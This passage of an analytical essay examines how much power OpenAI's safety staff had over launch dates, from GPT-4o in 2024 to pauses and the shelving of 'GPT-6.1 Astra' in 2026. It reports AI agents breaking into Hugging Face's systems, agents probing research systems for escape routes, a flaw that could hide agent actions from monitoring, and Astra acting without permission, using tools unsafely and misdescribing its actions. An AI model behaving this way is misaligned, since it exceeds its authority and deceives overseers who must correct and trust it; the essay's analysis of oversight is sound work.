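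OpenAI released the model in August 2025, at least two weeks later than Altman had planned. If his explanation is complete, this is the best documented case of OpenAI moving a date to allow more testing. But he did not say whether safety staff had asked for the extra time or he had decided on it himself. The model may also have needed other work, as it had a month earlier.

OpenAI slowed the development of its models in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July and early evidence then suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that many other workloads also remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted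 its largest planned training run on 28 August.

OpenAI admitted that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. In September it wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but because it had not previously announced a launch date, outsiders cannot tell how many days the launch was delayed.

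OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again after the incident of 20 September. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to the company's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI then fixed.

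Those results suggest that the pause was useful, but they don't show that 11 days were enough. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

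OpenAI does not always keep its launch dates, and GPT-6.1 Astra is the most direct example. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it would not. Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or described its actions inaccurately.

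Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted a statement in which Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. OpenAI held the model back even though it was more persistent than earlier models, an improvement customers would have noticed.

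The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* attributed the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. If so, staff found a fault, reported it and stopped a planned release, which is what the testing process is for. Outlets disagree about whether the release was delayed or cancelled.

The announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and a meeting of AI executives at the White House. OpenAI may not have chosen the timing, because the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Companies also do not usually want to tell developers about a missing product the day before their own conference, which makes it less likely that OpenAI timed the news to look cautious.

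### Why did OpenAI wait in these cases?

OpenAI's leaders faced different evidence and different costs each time:

| Decision | What leaders knew | What a delay would cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Staff wanted more time; no failed test reported before launch | The chance to upstage Google | Date kept |
| o1, September 2024 | Some staff thought the model was not ready | A demonstration for investors | Released over objections |
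| Open-weight model, July 2025 | OpenAI wanted more tests; no failed test reported | Ground lost to Chinese open models | Release delayed |
| Training, August 2026 | Agents had broken into another company; Astra might be Critical | Slower research | Two-week pause, longer for the largest run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model had done poorly in alignment tests | A new product for October | Release shelved |

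A bad test result is much harder for a leader to dismiss than a request for more time. If staff ask for another week because they might find a problem, a leader can reply that they probably won't. Once a model has failed a test, the leader has to explain why the failure is acceptable. This makes it hard for staff to get a short testing period extended, because they need time to produce such a result.

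The open-weight model is the exception, because OpenAI reported no failure before delaying it. OpenAI could not have recalled that model after release, whereas it could withdraw a faulty version of GPT-4o from its own servers. Leaders could therefore have treated the two models differently even if they cared as much about safety in 2024 as in 2025.

The pauses of 2026 also followed public incidents. Another company had suffered an attack, so the danger that OpenAI's leaders weighed against a definite commercial loss was no longer hypothetical. The first warning also came from outside OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

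The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaping agents for weeks before the attack, and that it repeatedly continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Whether it ignored or missed the signs would matter a great deal in judging how much power staff had. If OpenAI ignored warnings from its staff, they still had little leverage in the early summer of 2026, but if it missed the signs, they may have had no warning to give.

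The risk of lawsuits probably made waiting more attractive too, though no document shows that lawyers influenced the decisions. By September 2026, bereaved families and the state of Florida were already using the GPT-4o test week against OpenAI in court. A leader who refused testers more time could expect a later lawsuit to quote the refusal. California didn't sue until November, after the pauses. But its complaint mentions earlier subpoenas, so OpenAI knew before November that the state was investigating.

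Delay had also become more acceptable by September 2026. Altman and other industry leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra while it held back the newer version. In May 2024, it had faced a rival's launch the day after its own. Staff may have gained influence over those two years, or OpenAI may have needed less persuading. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

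### Three readings of staff's power

The most pessimistic reading is that safety staff had little power over launches. Leaders reportedly refused them more time for GPT-4o and overruled them on o1, the Superalignment team did not get the computing power meant for it, and many researchers left. Murati's earlier delays also fit this reading if they depended on one executive's goodwill. OpenAI slowed down in 2026 after outsiders had suffered an attack, so the slowdown is weak evidence that staff persuaded leaders. But researchers' concerns apparently stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts against this reading.

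A second possibility is that staff had power over a launch's conditions but not its date. This fits GPT-4o quite well, because leaders kept the 13 May date but agreed to a fallback version and released voice later. It also fits the restrictions on GPT-6.1 Astra. Conditions are often easier for a company to accept than delay, since it can still announce the product on the day it has chosen. But only one anonymous member of the preparedness team has described the fallback plan, and infrastructure may explain the voice delay as well as safety does. The open-weight model and Astra also show that dates could move, at least in later years.

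OpenAI's defenders could argue instead that staff had no good reason to delay GPT-4o. Employees expected it to pass, earlier versions had been tested, and the published results were mostly far below the limits. On this view, leaders didn't override a safety judgement by keeping the date, because nobody had judged the model unsafe. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra then looks like the same policy of releasing only models that pass, with a different result.

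This is a reasonable defence of the decision to launch GPT-4o, but a weaker defence of the schedule, because a pass is less reliable when testing is rushed. It does not work for o1 if Fortune's source is right that some staff thought the model was not safe enough.

For GPT-4o, the evidence seems to fit best, by a small margin, with safety staff having power over the launch conditions but not the date. The evidence for o1 suggests that staff had less power, but it comes from a single source. A strong piece of evidence against the bleakest reading would be a case where safety staff asked for more time before a commercially important launch, when no test had yet failed, and got it. Murati's earlier delays may include such a case, but nobody has named the models involved.

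The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Employees who lose an argument over a launch date have more reason to call a reporter than those who win one. Delays that staff obtained before OpenAI announced a date would leave no public record, so the known cases probably make staff look less influential than they were. OpenAI's own announcements have the opposite bias, because a company gains more from calling a delay a safety decision than from admitting that the product was not finished.
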